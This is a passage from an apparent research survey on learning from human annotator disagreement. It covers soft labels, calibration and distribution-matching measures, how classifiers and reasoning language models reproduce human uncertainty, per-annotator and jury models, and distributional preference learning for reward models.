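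Soft labels did not make accuracy more stable. On disputed images, accuracy varied more with soft labels than with hard ones in four of the six combinations of network and dataset. This makes sense if soft labels mainly specify how confident a network should be, which hard labels do not.

### Soft labels made by a machine

Ambiguous-MNIST came with free soft labels produced by a network. On disputed images, networks trained on those labels chose the digit with the highest probability in the labels 77% to 88% of the time, but the digit most people preferred only 54% to 56% of the time. Networks trained on the human soft labels chose the digit most people preferred 60% to 65% of the time.

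Networks also learned little from the machine's labels about which images people find hard. For the network with two hidden layers, confidence in an image's label correlated with the share of annotators who were unsure at −0.72 after training on human soft labels, −0.38 after training on the most popular answers, and −0.10 after training on the machine's labels. The researchers measured confidence during the last passes of training, so these correlations partly reflect how closely the network had fitted its labels.

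Pavlovic and colleagues caution that the result applies to one way of generating images and labels. A better labelling model might come closer to human judgement. But their study shows that soft labels don't always assign uncertainty to the images that people are uncertain about.

### Test data from a different source

Wright and Augenstein (2022), in *Multi-View Knowledge Distillation from Crowd Annotations for Out-of-Domain Generalization*, tested soft labels on language tasks where the test data came from a different source than the training data. They trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on four tasks:

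- textual entailment, with 800 sentence pairs for training and SNLI for testing
- finding claims of cause and effect in medical sentences, with 975 sentences for training
- labelling parts of speech, with tweets for training and newspaper articles for testing
- detecting toxic comments, with different groups of people labelling the training and test comments

They made soft labels in four ways. Two used only the votes, taking either the plain vote share or a softmax of the vote counts. The other two estimated how reliable each annotator was, one using Dawid-Skene and the other using MACE. MACE estimates how likely each annotator is to be answering carelessly, for example by giving the same answer every time.

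No single method worked best on every task. The softmax labels did well on entailment and medical sentences but badly on toxic comments, while the two reliability models did the opposite. Wright and Augenstein therefore combined the four labels for each item. Besides the plain average, they tried the *Jensen-Shannon centroid*, which is the distribution with the smallest total Jensen-Shannon divergence from the four labels. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two distributions is the average of their KL divergences to the midpoint between them.

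They expected the centroid to be less sensitive than an average to one unusual label. Suppose three methods give "yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. The average is 0.70 and the centroid is about 0.74, closer to the two that agree. The centroid isn't always less sensitive, though. For 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9, the average is 0.50 and the centroid is about 0.51, slightly closer to the unusual label. When they trained on soft labels alone, the centroid was the best or nearly the best choice on every task. Combining the methods rarely beat the best single method by much, but it removed the need to guess in advance which one that would be.

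To score uncertainty, they applied temperature scaling to each model using half of the test data, then measured its loss on the other half. This removes any advantage a model gets just from being less confident overall. Soft labels still improved the score on every task except part-of-speech tagging. The gains were largest on entailment and medical sentences, which had little training data. On those two tasks, training on soft labels alone also gave better predictions than training on the reference labels.

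For part-of-speech tagging, training on the reference labels alone worked best. Wright and Augenstein suggest that the dataset favoured these labels. Its makers produced them by correcting the output of a program trained on *Wall Street Journal* articles, which were also the source of the test data. The crowd annotators saw only three words at a time.

The toxicity results show that labels closer to the reference labels don't always train better models. The most likely answer under the plain vote share matched the reference label on 78% of the training comments, compared with 73% for Dawid-Skene, but models trained on the Dawid-Skene labels did better on the test. Different people had labelled the test comments, and people often disagree about toxicity. A model trained on majority votes scored almost 20 points lower on F1 than one trained on the reference labels, and training on the better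 soft labels closed much of that gap.

### How many annotators the gains required

The best-supported gain is in the probabilities a model gives to disputed items. This gain remained when Pavlovic and colleagues held the most popular answer fixed, and about six annotators per image were enough to produce it. Accuracy also still improved, but only slightly on handwritten digits. Pavlovic and colleagues didn't vary the number of annotators, so fewer may be enough, and they tested only small networks on images of digits. In Wright and Augenstein's study, the two tasks with the clearest gains had ten annotators per sentence pair and at least fifteen per medical sentence.

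Lalor and colleagues suggest that 15 to 20 votes per item are nearly as good as 1,000. Vote shares from samples of that size were close to those from all 1,000 votes. They also retrained one network ten times with 20 randomly chosen annotators and got an average accuracy of 76.9%, compared with 76.7% with all 1,000. But this network had also scored 76.7% with SNLI's own labels. Since using 1,000 votes hadn't improved its accuracy, the comparison can't show whether 20 votes would preserve an improvement.

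Collecting detailed replies from a few annotators can take longer than collecting votes from many. A full reply in CIFAR-10S took a median of 32 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds for a vote in CIFAR-10H, so six replies took 192 seconds per image and 51 votes took 92. Asking six people for only the most likely category and its probability would have taken an estimated 77 seconds, and it raised the cross-entropy only from 1.28 to 1.32. Detailed replies make most sense when annotators are scarce, as with medical specialists, because even one reply per image records some of the annotator's doubt, whereas a single vote gives only a hard label.

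## Whether the models' uncertainty is appropriate

A model can match human opinion exactly and still score badly on calibration. Suppose 60% of people say "yes" on every item, and researchers treat the majority answer as correct. A model that outputs 0.6 for "yes" every time matches opinion exactly, but its expected calibration error is 0.4, because its confidence is 60% and its accuracy is 100%. The model could reduce the error to zero only by outputting 1, which would misrepresent opinion.

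Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, demonstrate the problem on the SNLI pairs in ChaosNLI. They scored the vote shares of the 100 annotators as if a model had produced them. The vote shares had a calibration error of 0.25, compared with 0.14 for RoBERTa trained on SNLI's hard labels, so a model that reproduced the vote shares exactly would score worse than RoBERTa. They conclude that researchers should instead compare a model's output with the human judgement distribution on each item.

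This conclusion assumes that the model should report how opinion is divided. If the majority is nearly always right, as under Condorcet's assumptions, an output of 0.6 is underconfident about the truth. The measured calibration error comes from the choice of label rather than the formula. If researchers scored the same model against one randomly chosen vote per item, about 60% of those votes would be "yes", and the error would be close to zero.

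Leznik (2026), in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, proposes a version of expected calibration error for soft labels. In each bin, it compares the model's average output with the average soft label instead of with the share of hard labels that are "yes". In one of Leznik's simulations, the hard labels come from rounding each item's true probability to 0 or 1. A model that outputs the true probabilities has an error of zero on the soft version but 0.115 on the ordinary one, whether there are 500 items or 10,000.

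Leznik also argues that ordinary calibration error favours overconfident models when the labels are real outcomes, because a forecast of 0.51 is far from both 0 and 1. This is mistaken, because the measure averages the outcomes in each bin before comparing them with the forecasts. If 51 of 100 events happen, a model that forecasts 0.51 for every event has an error of 0, while one that forecasts 0.99 for every event has an error of 0.48.

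### Choosing a measure

| Question | Suitable measures | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| How often is the answer true? | calibration error, Brier score | many items with known outcomes |
| Does the output match people's votes on each item? | KL divergence, total variation | many votes per item |
| Do a model's ratings match people's slider ratings? | Wasserstein distance | many ratings per item |
| Is the model unsure about the same items as people? | rank correlation | many items, with several replies each |

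Measures that average over a bin can miss large errors on individual items, even with soft labels. If 90% of people say "yes" to one item and 10% say "yes" to another, a model that outputs 0.5 for both has a soft calibration error of zero, even though its output is wrong by 0.4 on each item.

*Total variation* is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, which is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other. If people's vote shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and a model outputs 0.9, 0.1 and 0, the total variation is (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.3. The KL divergence from the votes to the model is infinite, because the model gives zero probability to an answer that some people chose. Total variation is therefore easier to interpret when models are very confident.

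Total variation needs many votes per item. On yes/no items it equals the absolute error, so if researchers have only one vote per item and 60% of the votes are "yes", a model scores best by outputting 1, which rewards overconfidence. With single votes, total variation is therefore not a proper scoring rule (a score that is best when the model outputs the true distribution), although Baan and colleagues call it one. Squared error and cross-entropy don't have this problem.

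*Wasserstein distance* suits ratings on a scale. It is the average distance that one set of ratings would have to move to match another. If everyone gives 70 and a model gives 71, the distance is 1, whereas total variation would treat the two answers as completely different. If half the people give 5, half give 95 and the model always gives 50, the distance is 45.

### Disagreement that a model shouldn't copy

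Matching the spread of people's answers is a poor aim if their disagreement comes from mistakes. One ChaosNLI pair describes an elderly woman who "crafts a design on a loom", followed by the statement that she is sewing. Of 100 annotators, 35 chose entailment, 31 neutral and 34 contradiction. Looms are for weaving, so some of those who chose entailment had probably confused the two crafts. A model that gives entailment a low probability may therefore capture the sentence's meaning better than one that matches the votes by spreading its probability evenly.

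Careful screening reduces such errors without removing them. To screen annotators for ChaosNLI, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020, *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*) first assembled a set of clear examples, on which more than 95% of 50 annotators agreed. For the SNLI and MNLI pairs (MNLI is a similar dataset with more varied texts), about 40% of applicants failed an entry test of five clear examples. The researchers then mixed more clear examples into the work and blocked anyone whose accuracy on them fell below 75%. Even so, annotators' average accuracy on the clear examples levelled off at around 92%. Some of the other 8% may reflect real minority opinions, but a model trained to match these votes would also learn to predict careless answers.

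Vague instructions are another source of disagreement. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated yes/no classification tasks from 14 political science studies, using 100 texts from each. Three trained coders (the researchers themselves), 165 crowd workers and 13 language models followed the same written instructions. When the researchers clarified one vague set of instructions, people agreed more with one another and with the models. A model trained to reproduce the original disagreement would have learned the effects of the vague instructions.

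They also found that crowd workers agreed with the trained coders much less than recent language models did. Whether a model matches people therefore depends on which people supply the votes. Baan and colleagues accept that careless annotators can distort the human distribution, and that no single population's uncertainty is universally correct. Their measures make most sense after researchers have removed the errors they can identify, and on questions where no outside answer exists.

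### Classifiers trained on hard labels

In an early test, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, whose slider study found two peaks in the human judgements on some items, also examined whether a model trained on ordinary labels would learn the spread of opinion without being shown it. They trained BERT separately on each of their five datasets, and divided the human slider into equal thirds to get contradiction, neutral and entailment.

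To be fair to BERT, the comparison included only the 289 pairs on which its answer, the original label and the new majority answer were the same. Even on these pairs, the cross-entropy between BERT's probabilities and people's replies was 0.37. It would have been about 0.03 if the replies had been random draws from BERT's probabilities.

BERT's confidence depended more on the dataset than on the individual pair. On the RTE2 dataset, where it matched only 46% of the original labels, it spread its probability over several labels for nearly every pair. On SNLI, where it matched 89%, it usually gave most of the probability to one label. This is reasonable if confidence is meant to track accuracy, but it doesn't identify the pairs people disagree on.

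Nie and colleagues tested nine models, including BERT and RoBERTa, after training them on more than 900,000 SNLI and MNLI pairs with hard labels. The table gives the *Jensen-Shannon distance* (the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence) between each set of probabilities and the vote shares of 100 people, so lower is better.

| Source of probabilities | SNLI pairs | MNLI pairs |
|---|---|---|
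| Nine models | 0.22 to 0.24 | 0.31 to 0.32 |
| Equal probability for each label | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Another 100 people | 0.06 | 0.07 |

On the MNLI pairs, every model did slightly worse than a baseline that gave each label a probability of one third. DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, had the lowest accuracy on both sets but the lowest KL divergence between its predictions and people's judgements, probably because it was less confident.

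The researchers had chosen pairs on which only three of the original five annotators agreed, which makes equal probabilities a much better guess than usual. Equal probabilities would have done badly on the 100 SNLI pairs with five matching votes in a pilot study, where the average entropy of 50 new votes was 0.31 bits, compared with 0.80 on the contentious SNLI pairs.

The models' accuracy also fell from about 90% on the pairs with the most human agreement to about 50% on those with the least. Less confidence on contentious pairs would therefore have been appropriate by either standard, since it would have matched people's votes better and reflected how often the models disagreed with the majority.

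Temperature scaling, a simple correction, doesn't achieve this. Baan and colleagues applied it to RoBERTa with T = 2, the value that gave the lowest calibration error on the test pairs themselves. The table shows the effect. The *entropy gap* is the average absolute difference between the entropy of the model's output and that of the votes.

| Output | Calibration error | Total variation from votes | Entropy gap |
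|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| RoBERTa after scaling | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| The vote shares themselves | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Scaling removed most of the calibration error but only a small part of the distance from human opinion. It applies the same formula to every pair, so it can't adjust specifically for contentious pairs. Scaling left fewer very large mismatches, but also fewer nearly perfect matches. Before scaling, RoBERTa's entropy was too low by 0.26 on average, and afterwards it was too high by 0.12. Random samples of 20 human votes came much closer to the full 100 than RoBERTa did, with or without scaling.

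*Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) found a similar problem with images. Singh and Pakrashi trained eight classifiers on hard labels from two datasets. In FER+, up to ten people sorted each face into one of eight expressions, and the majority vote became the training label. In CIFAR-10, each training image had a single label, and the human votes on the test images came from CIFAR-10H. The rank correlation between a model's uncertainty and the entropy of the votes ranged from 0.24 to 0.55. The match was closer on FER+, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to attribute this to the majority-vote labels.

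Singh and Pakrashi put more emphasis on the images where all eight models chose the same category even though people's votes were divided. These were 50.4% of the CIFAR-10H images and 33.5% of the FER+ images. They consider these critical failures because the models' agreement hides the ambiguity.

The CIFAR-10H figure is less alarming than it seems, because an image counts as "divided" whether one annotator out of about 51 dissented or the votes split evenly. If each annotator made a random slip on just 2% of images, all 51 would agree on 36% of them (0.98⁵¹), almost exactly the share on which they did agree. Slips can't explain all the disagreement, because the second most common answers were often sensible ones, such as horse for deer. The FER+ figure is stronger evidence of real disagreement, because ten annotators would each have to slip about 12% of the time to produce as much disagreement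 as the study found.

### Eight reasoning models on everyday likelihoods

The tests described so far used models trained on hard labels for the task. Most of the recent tests instead prompt general-purpose language models trained on vast amounts of other material. These tests show whether such models reproduce human uncertainty, but not how training on merged labels would affect the models' uncertainty.

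In ProbCOPA, Kamath and colleagues compared people's ratings with those of eight models from 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. All eight are *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before answering. The researchers gave each model the same 210 items and the same guide to the scale, and collected 30 answers per item, each a number from 0 to 100.

The models agreed well with people about effects that people considered very likely or very unlikely. They agreed less on items with a median human rating near the middle, because they rarely gave middling answers. GPT-5 gave more middling answers than the other models but still seldom chose values close to 50. A second group of people re-rated a sample of 30 items, and their medians were similar to the first group's even on the middling items. The Wasserstein distance between the two groups of people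 was far smaller than the distance between people and any model.

The models' answers varied less as well. On every item, people's ratings were more spread out than Gemini 3's, and the other models almost never varied more than people. The researchers tried several remedies on the sample of 30 items:

- Raising the *sampling temperature*, which makes a model choose less likely words more often, increased the variation. But many replies turned into endless random text before the variation reached human levels.
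- Asking a model to answer as a different person each time, such as a 23-year-old barista in Ottawa, had little effect.
- Allowing more reasoning never changed a model's median answer by a statistically significant amount.

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, found that reasoning had a larger effect, though in both directions. They tested 60 setups on three tasks. The kind of reasoning that models learn from problems with checkable answers worsened their predictions of human disagreement. Asking models trained on human feedback to reason step by step improved their predictions. One possible explanation is that training on problems with one correct answer teaches a model to settle on one answer.

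Low variation isn't necessarily a fault, because 30 answers from one model are more like one person answering the same question 30 times than 30 people answering it once. The ratings in ProbCOPA come from different people, and the researchers didn't ask anyone to rate an item repeatedly, so the study can't show whether a model is more consistent than an individual person.

A model that gives the same answer every time may still summarise opinion well. Suppose people's ratings are spread evenly between 20 and 80. A model that always answers 50 gives their mean and median, but its Wasserstein distance from the ratings is 15. A model that always answers 85 has a distance of 35. Neither model's answers vary, but only the second model misrepresents typical opinion. Kamath and colleagues' stronger evidence of a mismatch is therefore that the models avoid the middle of the scale, since this affects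 their typical answers as well as the spread.

The study measures only how closely the models match people, so it doesn't show that the models are wrong about the world. One item is about how likely it is that a girl's father read her a story because she looked pale. Nobody has a record of how often this happens, so the study can't show whether a low rating or a middling one is better calibrated.

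The models' written reasoning contained some information about people's disagreement that their answers left out. Gemini 3 wrote more before answering items on which people's ratings were more spread out, with a rank correlation of 0.50. For the six other models whose reasoning length was available, the correlation ranged from 0.14 to 0.36. In 90 of the 100 reasoning samples the researchers read, the model considered alternative outcomes. For example, one model considered that the owner of a bicycle with a flat tyre might replace the tube or take the bike to a shop instead of pumping up the tyre.

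Kamath and colleagues also tried Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model, and report its results separately. It usually gave the same number all 30 times and almost never showed any reasoning. The researchers suspect that the system classified the questions as too easy to need reasoning, but they could not confirm this. The result is hard to interpret because a constant answer could be a good or a bad estimate.

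### Disagreement between different models

If one model's answers vary too little, the differences between several models might be more informative. Kamath and colleagues pooled the answers of all eight models and found that the result was closer to human opinion than individual models' answers were. It was still much further from human opinion than the second group of people's answers were.

Nakamura and colleagues found more encouraging results in their political science tasks, where 13 language models disagreed with one another more on texts that divided the three trained coders. The researchers suggest using this disagreement to choose which texts people should review and to find gaps in the instructions. This could save effort even if the models don't split the same way people do, because the method only needs to identify the difficult texts.

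Most of the instructions were written from descriptions in the published articles, with a language model's help, so some of the shared difficulty may come from those instructions. The main findings held in a repeat analysis of three studies with original, more detailed instructions. But three coders are too few to test whether the models reproduce the proportions of human opinion, because the coders can only agree or split two to one on a yes/no question.

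In Singh and Pakrashi's study, by contrast, disagreement among the eight image classifiers was only slightly better than a single model's uncertainty at identifying the images that divided people. This difference may arise because the image classifiers learned from the same hard labels and would tend to pick up the same errors, while the language models came from several developers and ranged widely in size and age. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that other recent research on language models as annotators has found that their label distributions partly match human disagreement, though this varies from model to model.

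### Thirteen models on captions and photographs

Riedler and colleagues had the same five people judge statements about captions and then about the matching photographs. The researchers gave both versions to 13 models that accept images as well as text, drawn from five families and ranging from 2 to 27 billion parameters. They shuffled which of the letters A, B and C stood for which label, then read off the probability each model gave to each letter instead of sampling repeated answers. This measures how each model divides its probability among the labels in a single reply.

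| | Captions | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority answer | 70% to 91% | 45% to 62% |
| Average total variation from the five votes | 0.19 to 0.34 | 0.39 to 0.56 |
| Median rank correlation with human uncertainty | 0.235 | 0.147 |

The last row compares the entropy of a model's output with two signs of human uncertainty, the entropy of the votes and low average confidence. The correlations were statistically significant in 88% of comparisons for captions but only 54% for photographs. The models were therefore only slightly more likely to be unsure about items that people were unsure about.

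All these figures look worse than they should because five votes are a noisy standard. If the population is split 60/40, even a model that outputs exactly 0.6 and 0.4 will have an average total variation of 0.17 from the shares of five random votes. The noise also lowers correlations. A handful of votes ranks items by ambiguity only roughly, as Kohli's samples from ChaosNLI showed, so even a model that ranked items perfectly would fall well short of a correlation of 1. Riedler and colleagues also used only pairs that SNLI labels as neutral, so the results may not apply to clearer cases.

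Noise can't easily explain why the models did worse on photographs, since both versions had five votes from the same people. Part of the difference came from statements that the photograph contradicts. The best model chose the majority answer on only 42% of these, compared with 100% for the best model on statements that the photograph supports. The models still did worse on photographs when the comparison included only items with a neutral majority for the photograph.

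Entropy was higher for photographs than for captions in 11 of the 13 models, although people didn't disagree significantly more about the photographs. The extra uncertainty was therefore unwarranted if the models' uncertainty should match human disagreement. But all 13 models also agreed with the majority less often on photographs, so if the majority answers are correct, their lower confidence was appropriate.

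## Labels and models that keep the disagreement

The simplest way to distinguish item A from item B is to store the standard deviation of the replies beside their mean. It is 0 for item A and 0.45 for item B. But these two numbers don't fully describe how the replies are distributed. If half the annotators say 0.2 and half say 0.8, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.30. Replies spread evenly from 0 to 1 have the same mean and nearly the same standard deviation, 0.29. Researchers have therefore tried to keep more of the original replies, either in the label itself or by modelling the annotators.

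### A distribution over probabilities

A label can record the share of annotators whose judgements fall in each of ten equal bins between 0 and 1. The label for item B is then 0.5 in the lowest bin and 0.5 in the highest, while the label for item A is 1 in the bin that starts at 0.5. A model with one output per bin can learn such labels with ordinary cross-entropy. The 2025 language model with a token for each bin could represent both items, but each human label it was trained on had only one peak.

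A mixture of bell curves needs fewer numbers. Item B needs two equally weighted curves, centred on 0.05 and 0.95. Wang and colleagues fitted mixtures to their sentence-similarity ratings with a program that selected the number of curves, so it could use a single curve where that was enough.

A *Beta distribution* is a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Pinitas and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, use it for ratings of emotion. Their models predict the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the ratings, and a formula converts these into the curve:

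φ = μ(1 − μ)/σ² − 1, α = μφ, β = (1 − μ)φ

If α and β are both below 1, the curve has a peak at each end. For item B, φ is 0.25/0.2025 − 1 = 0.235, so α and β are both 0.117. The curve shows two camps but puts them at 0 and 1 instead of 0.05 and 0.95. About 30% of its area lies below 0.01, although nobody gave an answer that low. If half the annotators say 0.3 and half say 0.9, α is 1 and β is 0.67, so the curve rises steadily to a single peak at 1 and doesn't show two camps.

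Pinitas and Maglogiannis tested the method on recorded conversations from two datasets, SEWA (three annotators) and RECOLA (six). They scored predictions by concordance correlation, which reaches 1 only if predicted and actual values are identical. For ratings of how excited a speaker seemed, their best models with all features combined scored 0.78 on the mean and 0.65 on the standard deviation in SEWA, but only 0.24 and 0.07 in RECOLA. They also compared the predicted curves with human ones, but they had computed both from a mean and standard deviation with the same formula, so the comparison can't show whether the annotators' opinions really had that shape.

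### One output per annotator

In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) keep track of who gave each label. Their network has shared layers that process the text, followed by a small separate output layer for each annotator. The loss includes only the labels each annotator gave, so no annotator has to label every text.

All ten outputs should be near 0.5 on item A, while on item B five should be near 0.05 and five near 0.95. This can work even if annotators only vote, as long as the same people are in each camp from item to item and people's votes vary when they are unsure.

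The researchers trained BERT on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen annotators had labelled the posts for hate speech, with about three labels per post. The table gives F1 scores for predicting the majority label.

| Model | F1 | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| One output, trained on majority labels | 57.3 | 20.5 minutes |
| A separate network for each annotator | 53.5 | 158.4 minutes |
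| Shared network, one layer predicting all annotators | 56.9 | 22.8 minutes |
| Shared network, a separate layer for each annotator | 59.5 | 22.3 minutes |

Separate networks did worst, probably because each was trained on only one person's labels. In all three multi-annotator models, the variance of the predicted votes matched human disagreement better than the ordinary model's confidence did. But a network trained to predict the disagreement directly did about as well, with a correlation of 0.47, so separate outputs aren't necessary just to find contentious posts. The variance was also calculated after rounding each output to "yes" or "no", so ten outputs near 0.5 could give the same variance as five near 0 and five near 1. Without rounding, the variance would be much lower in the first case.

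The method needs many labels per person. On Reddit comments that 82 annotators labelled for six emotions, it did worse on four of the emotions than training on majority labels. Twenty-nine of the annotators had given fewer than 1,000 labels, and some had never marked a given emotion as present. Without them, the method did better on four emotions, but by less than one point each, well within the variation between runs.

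### Learned vectors and new annotators

Learning a short vector of numbers for each annotator takes less data than learning a separate output layer for each. One network combines any annotator's vector with any text, so one person's labels can improve its predictions for similar people.

Gantt, Kane and White (2020), in *Natural Language Inference with Mixed Effects*, used just two numbers per person for ratings between 0 and 1. One shifts all of a person's ratings up or down, and the other describes how strongly they favour the ends of the scale. For people with few ratings, the model keeps both numbers close to the average.

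They tested this on 7,936 sentence pairs with ten ratings each, from a pool of 1,108 annotators. They rescaled the rank correlation so that a constant guess scores 0 and the best possible model without information about the annotator scores 1. Their model scored 1.53, compared with 0.35 for an ordinary one. For annotators who weren't in the training data, it scored 0.20, below the ordinary model's 0.31.

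Giving each person a full output layer did no better (1.42), so Gantt and colleagues concluded that people differed mainly in how they used the scale. Their two-number model could represent item B if five of the annotators rated everything high, but it could not represent groups that swap sides from one item to the next, because a shift always moves a person's ratings in the same direction.

### Juries chosen from the annotators

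*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets whoever builds the system choose whose judgements count. The builder specifies the characteristics of twelve jurors, such as six women and six men. The program draws matching annotators from the dataset, predicts each one's rating and averages the predictions into a verdict. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up and reports the median verdict and how much the verdicts varied.

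Suppose the camps on item B correspond to two groups that the dataset records. A jury with six members from each group gives 0.5, the same as the plain mean. A jury with nine from the "yes" group and three from the other gives 0.725. The jury still merges opinions, but with openly chosen weights. If the camps don't correspond to any recorded characteristic, the builder can't choose how many jurors come from each. The builder could still tell the items apart, because verdicts on item B would vary between juries with a standard deviation of about 0.13, while every jury would give 0.5 on item A.

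Gordon and colleagues used 107,620 online comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people. The 17,280 annotators gave about 31 ratings each, far too few to train a separate output layer per person, so their model learns a vector of 32 numbers for each individual and group. A model trained on merged labels had an average error of 0.90 in predicting one person's rating. Adding information about the annotator's groups reduced the error to 0.81, and adding information about the individual reduced it to 0.61, so most of the improvement came from the individual's own ratings. The error for Black annotators fell from 1.12 to 0.65, close to the error for everyone else.

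The researchers also asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. The 16 usable juries had on average 2.9 times as many non-white members as the original pool of annotators, and using them changed the classification of 14% of comments. The choice of jury therefore affects how comments are classified, but this result doesn't show that the new classifications are better.

### Estimating opinion from a few labelled items

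Collecting many replies for every training item is expensive. Zhou, Nie and Bansal (2021), in *Distributed NLI*, started with RoBERTa models trained on hard labels and tried to recover the vote shares of 100 people in ChaosNLI. They tested four methods:

- A *deep ensemble* averages several networks trained from different random starting points.
- *Monte Carlo dropout* runs one network several times, switching off a random part of it each time, and averages the outputs.
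- *Recalibration* applies temperature scaling, with T chosen to fit the vote shares on 100 other items.
- *Distillation* uses one of the other methods (here recalibration) to produce soft labels for the whole training set, then trains a new network on them.

| Output | KL divergence, SNLI pairs | KL divergence, MNLI pairs | Jensen-Shannon distance, MNLI pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
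| Ordinary network | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Recalibration | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Distillation | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Other people | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

On the MNLI pairs, recalibration reduced the KL divergence by 77% but the Jensen-Shannon distance by only a third. KL divergence penalises confident errors heavily, so much of the gain probably comes from making the outputs less extreme. Recalibrating on ten labelled items worked almost as well as on 100, with a KL divergence of 0.19 either way. The divergence was 0.37 when the researchers fitted T to the majority answers on the 100 items instead of the vote shares.

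None of these methods would distinguish item A from item B, because they estimate only vote shares. Zhou and colleagues compare the networks in an ensemble to people drawn from a population. But networks trained on the same labels differ because of their random starting points and the order of the training data, so a split between them is weak evidence of a split between people. Temperature scaling wouldn't help a model that outputs bins either, because it never changes which of two bins is more likely and so can't turn one peak into two.

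### How the methods compare

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition called Learning With Disagreements. Fifteen teams submitted predictions on up to four datasets, and could predict the distribution of replies, each annotator's own reply, or both. One dataset contains a real example similar to item B. Four people rated how similar in meaning "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" are, on a scale from −5 to 5. Their ratings were −3, −1, 4 and 5, so the mean is 1.25, which is more than two points from every rating.

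The three best systems overall predicted individual annotators' labels and then combined the predictions into a distribution. Opt-ICL and DeMeVa gave language models examples of each annotator's earlier labels, while twinhter trained a BERT-based model on pairs of texts and annotators. The table gives the distance between predicted and actual distributions (lower is better). The scores are Wasserstein distances for sarcasm and paraphrase, and versions of *Manhattan distance* (the sum of the absolute differences) for the other two.

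| Dataset | Annotators | Opt-ICL | DeMeVa | twinhter | Always the most common distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 872 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 1.17 |
| Irony | 506 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Paraphrase | 4 | 1.20 | 1.12 | 0.98 | 3.23 |
| NLI | 4 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

The largest relative gains were on the paraphrase and NLI datasets, where the same four people labelled every item and explained their answers. On the irony dataset, which had 506 annotators, only Opt-ICL predicted individual replies significantly better than always guessing the most common label (28.9% error compared with 31.6%). Every annotator in the tests had also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't test whether the systems work for new people.

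PromotionGo tied for first place in predicting the distribution of replies on irony without using any information about annotators. It trained directly on absolute error, which matches the competition's score but is minimised by the median rather than the mean, so a good score doesn't guarantee a good estimate of average opinion.

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys more than 120 works and concludes that the most successful models use *partial pooling*. These models treat annotators as different but related, and when an annotator has given few labels, they rely more on other annotators' labels. Gantt and colleagues' model is an example. Another compromise is to group annotators who tend to agree and model each group. A 2026 paper titled *Beyond Majority Voting* (unrelated to the paper of the same name on language models' answers) reports that grouping beats both majority labels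 and separate models for each annotator, and needs less computation than the separate models.

Xu and Jurgens find that few models predict the whole distribution of opinion, though newer ones increasingly do. How individual predictions are turned into a distribution also affects the result. In *The Whole Is Bigger Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2024), which predicts ratings of emotion, changing how the predicted ratings were smoothed into a curve cut the total variation from 0.55 to 0.50.

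Evidence on whether demographic information helps is mixed. It made a negligible difference to Opt-ICL once the model had examples of a person's earlier labels, but nationality and ethnicity improved another team's predictions.

### Two camps in preference training

Developers often train chatbots by showing people two replies and asking which is better. A *reward model* learns from these choices to score replies, and developers then train the chatbot to give replies that score highly. Under the usual *Bradley-Terry* model, the probability that people prefer the first reply is e^u₁ / (e^u₁ + e^u₂), where u₁ and u₂ are the two scores. If 60% choose the first reply, the gap between the scores is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. The gap is the same whether everyone leans slightly towards that reply, or 60% strongly prefer it and 40% strongly object.

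In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that this training ranks replies by *Borda count*, the average probability that a reply beats the others. They give the example of a college-admissions chatbot with mostly high-income users, who would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. If the information makes 80% of users worse off by 1 point and the other 20% better off by 20 points, the average gain is 3.2 points. But a reply with the information loses 80% of comparisons against one without it, so it gets the lower score.

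They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Ordinary training recovers it if the variation between people follows the same pattern for every reply and meets some mild conditions.

Their alternative gives each reply a distribution of scores. In one version, this is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the probability that the first reply wins is

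Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

where Φ(x) is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of x. A 60/40 split requires the fraction in brackets to be 0.25. The gap between the means could be 0.25 with a combined spread of 1, which represents a slight lean, or 2.5 with a combined spread of 10, which represents strong disagreement.

Comparing only one pair of replies doesn't show which spread is right, so the model has to learn the spread from comparisons with other replies. Suppose everyone scores a good reply 1 and a bad one −1. A bland reply with a mean of 0 and a spread of 0.5 beats the good reply 2% of the time and the bad one 98% of the time. A divisive reply with the same mean and a spread of 10 beats the good reply 46% of the time and the bad one 54% of the time.

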